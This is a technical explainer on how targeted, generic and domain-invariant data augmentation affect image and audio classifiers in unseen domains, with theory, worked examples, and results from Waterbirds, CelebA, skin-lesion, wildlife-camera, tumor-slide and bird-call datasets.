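$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}] \le C\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

The proof relies on having many domains in few dimensions, which gives a reliable estimate of how domains vary. With high probability, the variance among the training domains is at least $r\tau^2$ in every robust direction and not much more than $\tau^2$ in any of them, so the trained weights are close to the best ones. The $1/D$ term accounts for the unlikely samples in which this fails. The bound shrinks roughly as $\ln D / D$, much as error in ordinary regression shrinks with the number of examples.

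Domain-invariant augmentation also removes the association between the robust features and the label, so the weights on all domain-dependent features become zero. By Theorem 4, the excess risk is then exactly $C$, regardless of the number of domains $D$.

The proofs also imply that with unlimited data and $\gamma^2 > 1$, domain-invariant augmentation is never better than no augmentation. The loss in any one direction is largest when the weight there is zero. Standard training reaches this maximum only in directions its training domains miss, while domain-invariant augmentation reaches it in every direction.

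### A worked example

Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 10$, so that $\gamma^2 = 10$. Let $\beta_{\text{rob}}$ have length 1, and let there be 5 robust dimensions, 500 spurious ones and 250 training domains. The constant is

$$C = \frac{10 \times 10 \times 1}{11} \approx 9.09$$

Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the excess risk is at least

$$9.09 \times \left(1 - \frac{250}{505}\right) \approx 9.09 \times 0.505 \approx 4.59$$

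For targeted augmentation, choose $r = 0.3$. The numerator in the condition is $2 \times 7 \times \ln 5000 \approx 119.2$, and dividing it by $0.7^2$ gives 243, so 250 domains are just enough. The excess risk is at most

$$9.09 \times \left(\frac{1}{250} + \frac{119.2}{250 \times (1 + 3)^2}\right) \approx 9.09 \times (0.0040 + 0.0298) \approx 0.31$$

| Training | Excess risk with 250 domains |
|---|---|
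| No augmentation, or generic | At least 4.59 |
| Targeted | At most 0.31 |
| Domain-invariant | 9.09 |

For comparison, the best possible model has a squared error of 0.91 from the noisy readings alone.

Theorem 3 combines the two bounds to find a range of $D$ in which targeted augmentation is certain to beat no augmentation:

$$\frac{4\gamma^4}{(\gamma^2-1)^2}(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\ln(2p_{\text{dom}}) < D < p_{\text{dom}} - 4(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\ln(2p_{\text{dom}})$$

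It also requires $p_{\text{rob}}$ to be small relative to $p_{\text{dom}}$, since otherwise the range is empty. In the example, the range is 240 to 311 domains. The upper limit is conservative, because with 450 domains Theorems 1 and 2 still give at least 0.99 without augmentation and at most 0.10 with it.

The lower limit matters more in practice because real datasets often have few domains. Theorem 2 requires at least 108 domains with five robust dimensions, and at least 29 even with one. It therefore does not apply to the tumor-slide data, which has three training hospitals, or the bird recordings, which have nine training microphones.

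Having too few domains also limits what targeted augmentation can achieve, because the argument behind Theorem 1 applies to the robust features too. With three domains and five robust dimensions, the excess risk is at least 9.04 without augmentation, and at least 9.09 × (1 − 3/5) ≈ 3.64 even after augmentation has removed every spurious feature.

### Simulations with limited data

Gao and colleagues then simulated the model with finite training sets. They kept the 5 robust and 500 spurious dimensions and the ratio $\gamma^2 = 10$, and added 500 noise dimensions. They trained with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested on 1,000 new domains.

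With 100,000 examples in total, the results followed the theory. Without augmentation, error was high when there were few domains and fell slowly as their number grew. Generic augmentation did not help, while targeted augmentation reduced error substantially. With domain-invariant augmentation, error stayed high at every number of domains. The advantage of targeted augmentation extended beyond the range covered by Theorem 3.

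With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did help. A model with so little data can memorize examples by their noise features, and redrawing those features prevents this. Error with generic augmentation still fell only slowly as domains were added, and it stayed well above that of targeted augmentation for fewer than 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation beat both no augmentation and generic augmentation when there were few domains, but fell behind when there were more. With few domains, the model has barely learned how habitat relates to the label, so it loses little by ignoring habitat and benefits from no longer fitting hundreds of irrelevant features.

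When random flips or distortions improve accuracy at a new site, they may only have made up for a small training set, so a developer can't conclude that they removed the difference between sites.

### If the augmentation changes the wrong features

The theory assumes that targeted augmentation randomizes every spurious dimension and leaves the robust ones alone. Real augmentations can err in both directions.

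Suppose the augmentation also destroys one of the five robust dimensions, and that this dimension accounts for a fifth of the squared length of $\beta_{\text{rob}}$. By the same calculation as in Theorem 4, losing it adds 9.09/5 ≈ 1.82 to the excess risk. More domains do not reduce this amount. With 250 domains, the augmentation would still be better than none, but it would cause most of the remaining error.

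An augmentation that misses some of the spurious features still provides part of the benefit. If it randomizes only half of the 500 spurious dimensions, the lower bound with 100 domains falls from 7.29 to 5.53. The model can still use the other 250 dimensions to recognize domains.

The model may even rely more on the spurious features that remain. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove for a related linear model that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on the others. They also trained a network to predict whether the person in a celebrity portrait wears lipstick, and found that removing hair color as a cue made the network more sensitive to earrings.

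### If the augmentation changes the label

An altered copy should keep its original label only if the alteration does not change the correct label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. In the worked example, if one altered copy in ten should have had a label of the opposite sign, all the weights shrink by a fifth. Even with unlimited domains, this adds 11 × (0.2 × 10/11)² ≈ 0.36 to the excess risk from the robust features alone, which is more than the total of 0.31 in the table.

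Labels may also be wrong before augmentation, and every augmented copy then repeats the error. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) derive conditions under which augmenting mislabeled data does harm, both on familiar data and on new domains. They cite earlier experiments in which augmentation improved accuracy considerably when label errors were random, but helped little or not at all when the errors depended on image content. Labels that software extracts from radiology reports may well contain errors that depend on image content.

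### If new domains differ from the old ones

Gao and colleagues model training and test domains as random draws from the same population. The benefit of keeping robust features depends on this assumption, but the protection against spurious features does not, because a feature with zero weight causes no error however much it shifts.

Suppose habitat stops predicting the species, for example because the new cameras are in zoos. In the worked example, the true coefficient of the robust features is then zero, but the best model for the old population still gives them a weight of 10/11. Its squared error is 11 × (10/11)² ≈ 9.09 higher than that of a model trained with domain-invariant augmentation, which is the same increase that discarding habitat caused when it was predictive. The choice between targeted and domain-invariant augmentation depends on whether a relationship seen in the training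 domains will hold in new ones.

Developers rarely choose sites at random, so new domains may differ systematically from the old ones. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a general bound for such cases. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of domains and examples grows, but more training data does not reduce the part that measures how much the new domains differ from the training ones.

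Even when the population stays the same, the theorems describe average error over possible new domains, and a model with a low average can still fail at a particular hospital. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the probability that a randomly drawn domain has an error rate above a set threshold.

### If each domain supplies few examples

Unlimited data per domain let Gao and colleagues separate the effect of too few domains from the effect of too few examples. Zheng studies how the two interact. The number of examples needed per domain, $N$, satisfies

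$$N \ge \frac{a}{D} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the acceptable error and the complexity of the model. More cameras can make up for having fewer photographs from each, but only down to the minimum $b$. The derivation drops a positive term, so the formula gives a necessary number of examples, not a sufficient one.

With few examples, even an augmentation that keeps every label correct can increase error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three features and one training example. Suppose the label depends on feature 1 with a coefficient of 1 and does not depend on feature 2, and both features are zero in the training example. Training picks the model with the smallest weights that fits the data, so both features get a weight of zero.

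If we add an example in which both features equal 1, with the correct label, the smallest weights that fit it are one half each. If feature 1 has a variance of 1 and feature 2 a variance of 9 when the model is used, the expected squared error increases from 1 to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. The new example improves the weight on feature 1 but also puts a false weight on feature 2, which adds more error because feature 2 varies more. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the error cannot increase in this way once the original and added examples together vary in every direction.

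Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can have a similar effect. Suppose the label is $2z_1 + 2z_2$, the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2$, and $z_2$ is zero throughout the training data. Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$. With $s$, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which happens to give the correct formula. If $s$ were $z_1 - 2z_2$, removing it would help instead. Because groups differ in which features vary, removal can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another.

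This does not contradict Theorem 2. Khani and Liang's spurious feature is a function of the features that determine the label, so it carries indirect information about those that training missed. In Gao and colleagues' model, spurious features are independent of the label across the population and are useful only for recognizing the training domains.

Both of these 2020 studies find that unlabeled examples can prevent the loss. The developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label them, and then trains the robust model to agree with those labels as well.

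### The cost of stronger augmentation

Gao and colleagues consider augmentation that randomizes a feature completely, but in practice developers choose how strongly to alter an image. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) use information theory to analyze that choice in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*. They bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's expected loss on real data and its average loss on the augmented training set.

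Let $P$ be the distribution of real data, $P_{\text{aug}}$ the distribution after augmentation, $S$ the $m$ original training examples, $T$ the $n$ random transformations applied to each, and $W$ the trained model. In simplified notation, the bound is

$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_{\text{aug}})} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;W)}{n}}\right)$$

with the last term averaged over the training examples. $R$ reflects how widely the loss varies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the augmented data have moved from the real data and is zero when the two distributions match. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much the trained model reveals about its training examples, and a high value indicates memorization. $I(T;W)$ does the same for the particular transformations that training happened to use.

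Stronger augmentation makes individual examples harder to memorize, which reduces $I(S;W)$. But it also increases the divergence and can make the model depend more on which transformations it was trained on. More training examples shrink the memorization term, and more augmented copies of each example shrink the transformation term, but neither shrinks the divergence.

Bouyahia and colleagues work this out for normally distributed data with variance $s^2$, where augmentation adds random noise with variance $t^2$. In one dimension, the divergence term equals

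$$R\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}}$$

This comes to about 0.07$R$ if the added variance is a tenth of the original, 0.44$R$ if the two variances are equal, and 1.22$R$ if the added variance is ten times the original.

The paper also tests networks trained on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, with rotations and shifts of increasing strength. The bound and the measured gap both rose as augmentation got stronger, and the divergence accounted for most of the bound. The paper reports that moderate augmentation reduced memorization, but both information terms stayed fairly stable. These experiments are therefore better evidence that strong augmentation widens the gap than that moderate augmentation is best.

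A smaller gap does not always mean a more accurate model, because a model that does equally badly on training and real data has no gap. The bound also assumes that the real data come from the same distribution as the original training examples, so it treats any recoloring of a tumor slide as harmful if the new color is rare at the training hospitals, even if it is common at the hospital that will use the model.

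The result changes if $P$ stands for the whole population of domains. In the linear model of Gao and colleagues, spurious features are independent of everything else in that population. Replacing them with random values of the same spread leaves the distribution of individual examples unchanged, so the divergence is zero however much each example changes. Domain-invariant augmentation breaks the real link between habitat and label, so its divergence is positive. The divergence depends on whether the altered images could plausibly come from the population with the labels they carry. For a tumor slide, keeping it small means choosing a range of colors that other laboratories' stains produce.

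## Controlled experiments on constructed groups

Researchers can avoid the overlapping causes found at real hospitals by building the link between group and label themselves. They choose an attribute, make it agree with the label in most training images, and make it uninformative about the label in the test images. If a model then fails mainly where the attribute and label disagree, researchers can attribute the failures to its reliance on that attribute and know which difference an augmentation has to remove.

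### Waterbirds and undersampled CelebA

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu et al., 2020) lists the number of images in each group.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
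| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test set, only half do, so the background gives no information about the class.

CelebA needed a different change because sex was a useful cue for only one of the two hair colors. In the original training set, 94% of blond people are women, but so are about half of the non-blond people. Goel and colleagues kept only a random 4,054 of the 71,629 non-blond women, which made the non-blond class 94% men, so sex predicted hair color in both classes. Only the group shares changed, so every image is still an ordinary portrait.

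### Group DRO

Rebalancing and group DRO set the standard that an augmentation has to beat on these datasets. In simplified form, if $q_g$ is the weight of group $g$, $\ell_g$ its current loss and $\eta$ a step size, group DRO updates the weights by

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

The training step then weights each example in proportion to its group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.5, then with $\eta = 0.1$ the weights become 0.54 and 0.46. They keep moving apart until the harder group improves.

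Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often fails with large networks. Such a network can classify every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, so changing the group weights has little effect. The network still misclassifies new waterbirds on land. Group DRO worked well only when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by strongly penalizing large network weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

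| Setting | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When a network cannot fit all the training data, standard training concentrates its errors in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly.

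Rare groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the rarest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the most common one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

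After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with simple rebalancing and 91.4% with group DRO. Most of the possible gain over standard training therefore required no new images.

### Model patching

Goel and colleagues introduced model patching to add the missing content. The method learns to turn an image from one group into an image from another group of the same class, then trains the classifier to treat the two alike. They call their implementation CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching).

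The first stage trains a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images in opposite directions. For waterbirds, one replaces water with land and the other replaces land with water. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish translated images from real ones, and the translators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. With only this training, a translator could replace the bird too, because no pair of photographs shows the same bird on both backgrounds. CycleGAN therefore also penalizes differences between an image and the result of translating it to the other background and back. Goel and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each class, on as few as 56 images per background.

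The second stage uses coupled sets. A coupled set contains one image per group, all with the same class features. A gull over the sea and the same gull over a field would form one. The training data usually contain only one image from each set, so the CycleGAN generates an approximation of the set.

Let $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$ be the generated versions of image $x$, $f$ the classifier's predicted probabilities, and $\tilde{m}$ the average prediction over the generated versions. Two consistency losses measure disagreement:

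$$L_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\Vert\,\tilde{m}\big), \qquad L_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde{m}\big)$$

The first, $L_s$, is zero when the classifier gives every generated version the same prediction. If it assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 over water and 0.5 over land, $L_s$ is about 0.10. The second keeps the prediction for the real image close to the average prediction for its generated versions, so that the classifier does not respond to flaws the CycleGAN left.

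CAMEL adds these losses to a variant of the group DRO objective:

$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_{y}\ \max_{g \in G_y} L_g + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[L_s + L_t]$$

Here $G_y$ is the set of groups in class $y$, $L_g$ is the classification loss on group $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the consistency penalty. This objective finds the worst group within each class and averages over the classes, whereas Group DRO finds the worst group overall.

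### The bound on mutual information

The goal is a classifier whose prediction $\hat{Y}$ does not depend on the group $Z$ once the coupled set $[X]$ is fixed. The conditional mutual information $I(\hat{Y}; Z \mid [X])$ measures any remaining dependence and is zero when there is none. For two groups per class, Goel and colleagues prove that

$$I(\hat{Y}; Z \mid [X]) \le \mathbb{E}\left(\sqrt{L_s} + \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{CG}}^{(1)}} + \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{CG}}^{(2)}}\right)^2$$

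where each $L_{\mathrm{CG}}$ is a CycleGAN loss that measures how far the generated images of one group differ from real ones.

The proof first shows that the mutual information equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions on a true coupled set. The square root of this divergence is a distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the predictions for the real gull over the sea and the real gull over a field is therefore at most the sum of three distances, from the first real image to its generated version, from there to the generated version of the second image, and from there to the second real image. The middle distance is $\sqrt{L_s}$. The other two compare predictions on real and generated images, and these predictions cannot differ more than the images do.

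For this last step, the proof uses a discriminator that sees an original and its translation together. The experiments used the standard CycleGAN, which instead compares the two images' pixels, so the theorem motivates the method but guarantees nothing about the trained classifiers. A small bound doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a model that always predicts "landbird" satisfies it perfectly.

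Goel and colleagues also estimated how much information the classifier's internal features contain about the group. The classifier had to separate odd from even handwritten digits, and most odd training digits had a zigzag drawn over them. The estimate was 0.67 for standard training, close to the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with 0.33 for group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL. Worst-group accuracy for the three methods was 71.5%, 93.3% and 97.8%, respectively.

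### What CAMEL gained on Waterbirds

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbird on water | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| Worst group, averaged over three runs | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |

CAMEL made accuracy almost equal across the four groups, partly by lowering it in the two common ones. Based on these figures, average accuracy on data with the training set's group shares would be 90.5% for CAMEL and 96.8% for standard training. CAMEL is preferable only if the shares change or if errors in the rare groups matter more.

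The 83.8% for group DRO is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, but results from the two papers are not directly comparable. Sagawa and colleagues cropped each image toward its center, which removed some of the misleading background, while Goel and colleagues made the task harder by keeping the whole image.

On undersampled CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with standard training, 82.2% with group DRO and 83.9% with CAMEL. Group DRO and CAMEL are too close to rank, because the test set has only 180 blond men and the group DRO result had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs.

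Generated images contributed little on their own. On Waterbirds, standard training with CycleGAN images reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, four points more than standard training on the original images alone. With images from a related generator, Augmented CycleGAN, it fell below that baseline to 63.1%. The rest of CAMEL's gain depended on combining the images with the robust objective and the consistency penalty.

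### When consistency destroys accuracy

Goel and colleagues then replaced the CycleGAN with other sources of paired images and varied the penalty $\lambda$. In "group pairing", the classifier had to give matching predictions for two birds of the same class on different backgrounds. The heuristic augmentations were generic changes, including rotations, color shifts, erased patches and blends of two images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

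| Source of paired images | $\lambda = 20$ | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group pairing | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Heuristic augmentation | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CAMEL | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| CAMEL plus heuristics | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

At the strongest penalty, CAMEL improved, but heuristic augmentation fell from 88.5% to 79.2%, and the combination fell from 90.6% to 53.5%, not much better than guessing between two classes. Goel and colleagues explain that heuristic changes may leave the background's type unchanged while distorting features of the class. If a color shift alters a bird's plumage, a strong penalty for changing the prediction after the shift forces the classifier to stop using plumage color, while a mild penalty still allows some use of it. The experiment did not test which heuristic changes caused the drops.

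The table also weakens the case for learned translation. At its best setting, heuristic augmentation came within 0.6 points of CAMEL, a difference of about four images in a group of 642. However, the largest accuracy gap between groups of the same class was 6.5 points with heuristic augmentation and 3.1 with CAMEL. Much of CAMEL's benefit may come from training the model to make consistent predictions on two versions of the same bird image, whether or not the background changes from water to land.

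### Skin cancer and bandages

Goel and colleagues also applied CAMEL to a correlation they had not constructed. In the ISIC collection of skin images, colored bandages appear in about half of the benign cases and in none of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means "benign". CAMEL translated benign images between versions with and without a bandage. It left malignant images unchanged because there were none with bandages from which to learn the translation.

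| Method | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.6% | 0.925 |
| Group DRO | 65.0% | 0.895 |
| CAMEL | 77.5% | 0.925 |

Accuracy on malignant images rose from 65.6% with standard training to 78.9% with CAMEL. But AUROC stayed the same, so CAMEL was no better overall at ranking malignant images above benign ones. It may simply have called more images malignant, which a hospital could also do by lowering the threshold for an alarm. Which trained version the researchers selected mattered about as much as the method. When they selected versions by AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.9% for standard training and 66.7% for CAMEL.

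The most dangerous case, a malignant lesion beside a bandage, was also absent from the test images, so Goel and colleagues created examples by pasting bandages onto images of malignant lesions. Their heatmaps show CAMEL's attention moving from the bandage to the lesion, which is weaker evidence than an accuracy figure for that group would be.

### Mixing selected pairs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, avoid training an image generator. Their method, LISA, builds on mixup, which blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion $\rho$:

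$$x_{\text{mix}} = \rho x_i + (1-\rho) x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \rho y_i + (1-\rho) y_j$$

Ordinary mixup picks pairs at random. LISA uses two rules and chooses between them at random during training:

- Same label, different domain. On Waterbirds, where the domain is the background, this blends a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water. The background becomes a mixture while the label stays "waterbird".
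- Same domain, different label. This blends a landbird on water with a waterbird on water. The label changes with the mixing proportion while the type of background stays the same, so the background can't explain the label.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Mixup with random pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% |
| Rebalancing | 88.0% | 83.3% |
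| Mixup with random pairs, plus rebalancing | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% |

LISA gained 25.5 points over standard training on Waterbirds, but rebalancing alone gained 24.3. On CelebA, LISA beat rebalancing by six points, but most of that advantage disappeared when Yao and colleagues added ordinary mixup to rebalancing.

The selection rules themselves rebalance the data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. The second rule pairs every landbird on land with a waterbird on land, so the rare group supplies half of the images in the land pairs. If training uses the two rules equally often and both images in a pair count equally, waterbirds on land supply about 24% of all images. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) found in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that such implicit resampling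 explains much of the improvement reported for such methods.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a strong spurious correlation, LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or ordinary mixup. The theorem does not compare LISA with rebalancing. On five datasets whose test domains did not appear in training, LISA beat standard training by 0.9 to 6.8 points. On three of them, including the tumor slides, the researchers paired examples with the same label regardless of domain, so those gains do not come from deliberately pairing different domains. On datasets without a spurious correlation, ordinary mixup did better than LISA.

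### Changing the size of objects

Size is harder to split into two groups because it varies continuously, but researchers can control it by cutting objects out and rescaling them. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) does this for all of ImageNet. Software outlines each object, removes it and fills the hole. During training, ForAug pastes the object at a random position on a background from any class. It draws the object's size from a range set by the object's original photograph and the one that supplied the background. It also mixes in unaltered photographs, using more of them as training proceeds.

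The researchers tested the trained networks on the images that Fatima and colleagues built for their audit of object size. The table gives accuracy on centered objects without and with ForAug. The first two rows are for the same small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), trained with lighter and heavier generic augmentation.

| Network | Object fills 6%, own background | Object fills 25%, own background | Object fills 6%, random background |
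|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, lighter augmentation | 40.5% → 49.4% | 70.9% → 76.5% | 10.3% → 22.7% |
| Transformer, heavier augmentation | 46.3% → 44.7% | 73.3% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.6% → 52.3% | 73.2% → 75.2% | 23.0% → 27.4% |

ForAug helped most networks recognize small objects, but it helped with large ones too. For the transformer trained with lighter augmentation, the accuracy gap between large and small objects on their own backgrounds only narrowed from 30 to 27 points. With heavier augmentation, the gap widened slightly, from 27.0 to 28.5 points. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with pasting, because the test images also consist of pasted objects. But familiarity can't explain all of it, because accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose for the transformer with lighter augmentation, from 79.1% to 81.4%.

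The way objects were pasted had a large effect on accuracy. When Nauen and colleagues pasted objects onto complete photographs that still contained another object, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was only 31.3%, compared with 79.1% without pasting. Varying the size of the pasted objects added 11.4 points, removing the original object from the background added 25.7, and mixing in unaltered photographs added 12.5. Backgrounds from any class worked slightly better than backgrounds from the object's own class (81.4% against 80.7%), so keeping the context plausible did not help here.

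An earlier experiment, in *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (Pepik, Benenson and colleagues, 2015), tested more directly whether unequal training shares cause the difficulty with small objects. It used detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, and resized the training objects so that every size range had an equal share. Detection of small objects improved by only a couple of points of mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Small objects remained much harder to detect than large ones.

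Training a separate network for each range of sizes worked better, and combining those networks raised the overall score from 51.2 to 54.0. Pepik and colleagues conclude that a single network lacked the capacity to handle all sizes equally well. But the combination also had more parameters, and elsewhere in the study they found that combining different networks helped even without specialization. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which equal shares of the training data cannot restore.

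### How constructed groups differ from real ones

In the Waterbirds test set, the background is uninformative by design, so a method can discard it without losing anything useful. Domain-invariant and targeted augmentation are therefore equally suitable, and the dataset cannot test the distinction between them, which is central to Gao and colleagues' theory. In images from real wildlife cameras, the background also shows the habitat, which can help identify the species, so discarding it would remove useful information.

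The groups are few and known in advance, and every one has training examples. Group DRO, CAMEL and LISA all use group labels in training, although later comparisons also test LISA and last-layer retraining without them. Labels also help with tuning. Sagawa, Goel and their colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. A developer who had those images could add them to the training data.

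Backgrounds are also unusually easy to edit because a bird has a visible outline and the scene behind it can change without altering the bird. The traces left by photoacoustic machines had no such outline and were much harder to remove.

*SpurLens* (2025) tests multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on Waterbirds without training them on it, and finds significant accuracy gaps in all of them. The paper interprets the gaps as a sign of spurious correlations but cautions that such models may also err because the pasted images look artificial.

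A link between attribute and label also does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) examines eight common test datasets and adds two as checks. The first, Citybirds, copies the design of Waterbirds but uses urban and rural scenes, so a sound method of judging datasets should rate the two alike. In the second, models classify photographs taken in Europe and Asia as animals or plants. The continent is much harder to recognize than the class, so a model gains little from relying on it.

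## Tests on camera locations and hospitals unseen in training

Unlike Waterbirds, photographs from real wildlife cameras can be used to test whether an augmentation should preserve the habitat. New locations remain difficult for image classifiers. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of 47,279 images from Canadian parks in which the best network's accuracy was 95.6% at its training locations and 68.7% at new ones.

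Gao and colleagues tested their theory on three datasets whose test domains do not appear in training.

| Dataset | Training domains | Spurious feature | Robust domain-dependent feature | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | Details of the scene, such as the position of trees | Habitat | Paste the animal onto empty scenes from cameras that also recorded its species |
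| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | Stain color | Cell features linked to cancer stage | Stain color jitter |
| BirdCalls | 9 microphones | Microphone noise and recording level | Background sounds of the region, such as insects | Paste the call onto other recordings from the same region, then vary the recording level |

### How the augmentations work

The iWildCam training set has 129,809 photographs, of which 48,021 show no animal and can serve as backgrounds. Pasting an animal onto a background also requires an outline of the animal. The dataset's creators made these outlines with MegaDetector, which draws a box around any animal, and a second network, which traces the animal inside the box.

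In Camelyon17, the set of slide patches from five Dutch hospitals, tumor and normal patches are equally common at every hospital, so knowing the hospital does not reveal the label. Average color does differ between tumor and normal patches in the training data, however, and a model can gain accuracy there by learning a color threshold. Stain color jitter disrupts this shortcut. With $x$ for a pixel's color, $S$ for the dye amounts and $M$ for a fixed matrix that describes the color of each dye, it computes

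$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\big(-(a S + b)M\big)$$

Here $a$ lies between $1-s$ and $1+s$, and $b$ between $-s$ and $s$. Gao and colleagues set the strength $s$ between 0.05 and 0.1. At a strength of 0.1, a dye amount of 0.60 can become anything from 0.44 to 0.76.

Gao and colleagues assembled BirdCalls from public recordings made in Hawaii, the southwestern Amazon and the northeastern United States. It has 4,897 five-second clips, each containing a call from one of 31 bird species or no bird. The model receives each clip as a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time. Experts had drawn a box around every call, so the augmentation can copy the boxed call onto a birdless recording from the same region. It then shifts the colors of the spectrogram to imitate a different recording level. The three regions share almost no species, which makes regional background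 sounds a strong clue to the species.

### Results at new cameras, hospitals and microphones

Two of the datasets have very uneven classes, so Gao and colleagues scored them by macro F1. For one class, F1 combines precision $P$, the fraction of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall $R$, the fraction of the class that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model finds 20% of the leopards and is right in 80% of the images it labels "leopard", its F1 for leopards is 0.32. Macro F1, given here in percent, is the average F1 over all classes, so a species with ten images counts as much as one with ten thousand.

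The first number in each table cell is the score on new data from the training domains, and the second is the score on unseen domains.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best baseline | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 46.5 / 30.2 | 48.9 / 33.3 | 50.2 / 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 89.3% / 65.2% | 94.9% / 75.3% | 96.7% / 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 70.0 / 27.8 | 71.2 / 31.8 | 75.6 / 37.8 |

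The best baseline for photographs and slides was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen generic changes. Some of these alter color and contrast, which may be why it helped on the slides. For bird calls, the best baseline was a filter that removes high or low frequencies at random.

Methods that try to make domains indistinguishable did poorly. On Camelyon17, a method that penalizes a network when its features reveal the hospital reached 64.5%, slightly below standard training. LISA, which blends images of the same class from different domains, reached 73.6% on Camelyon17 but only 29.6 on iWildCam. On BirdCalls, varying the recording level without pasting scored 26.1, also below standard training, so the gain on that dataset depended on pasting.

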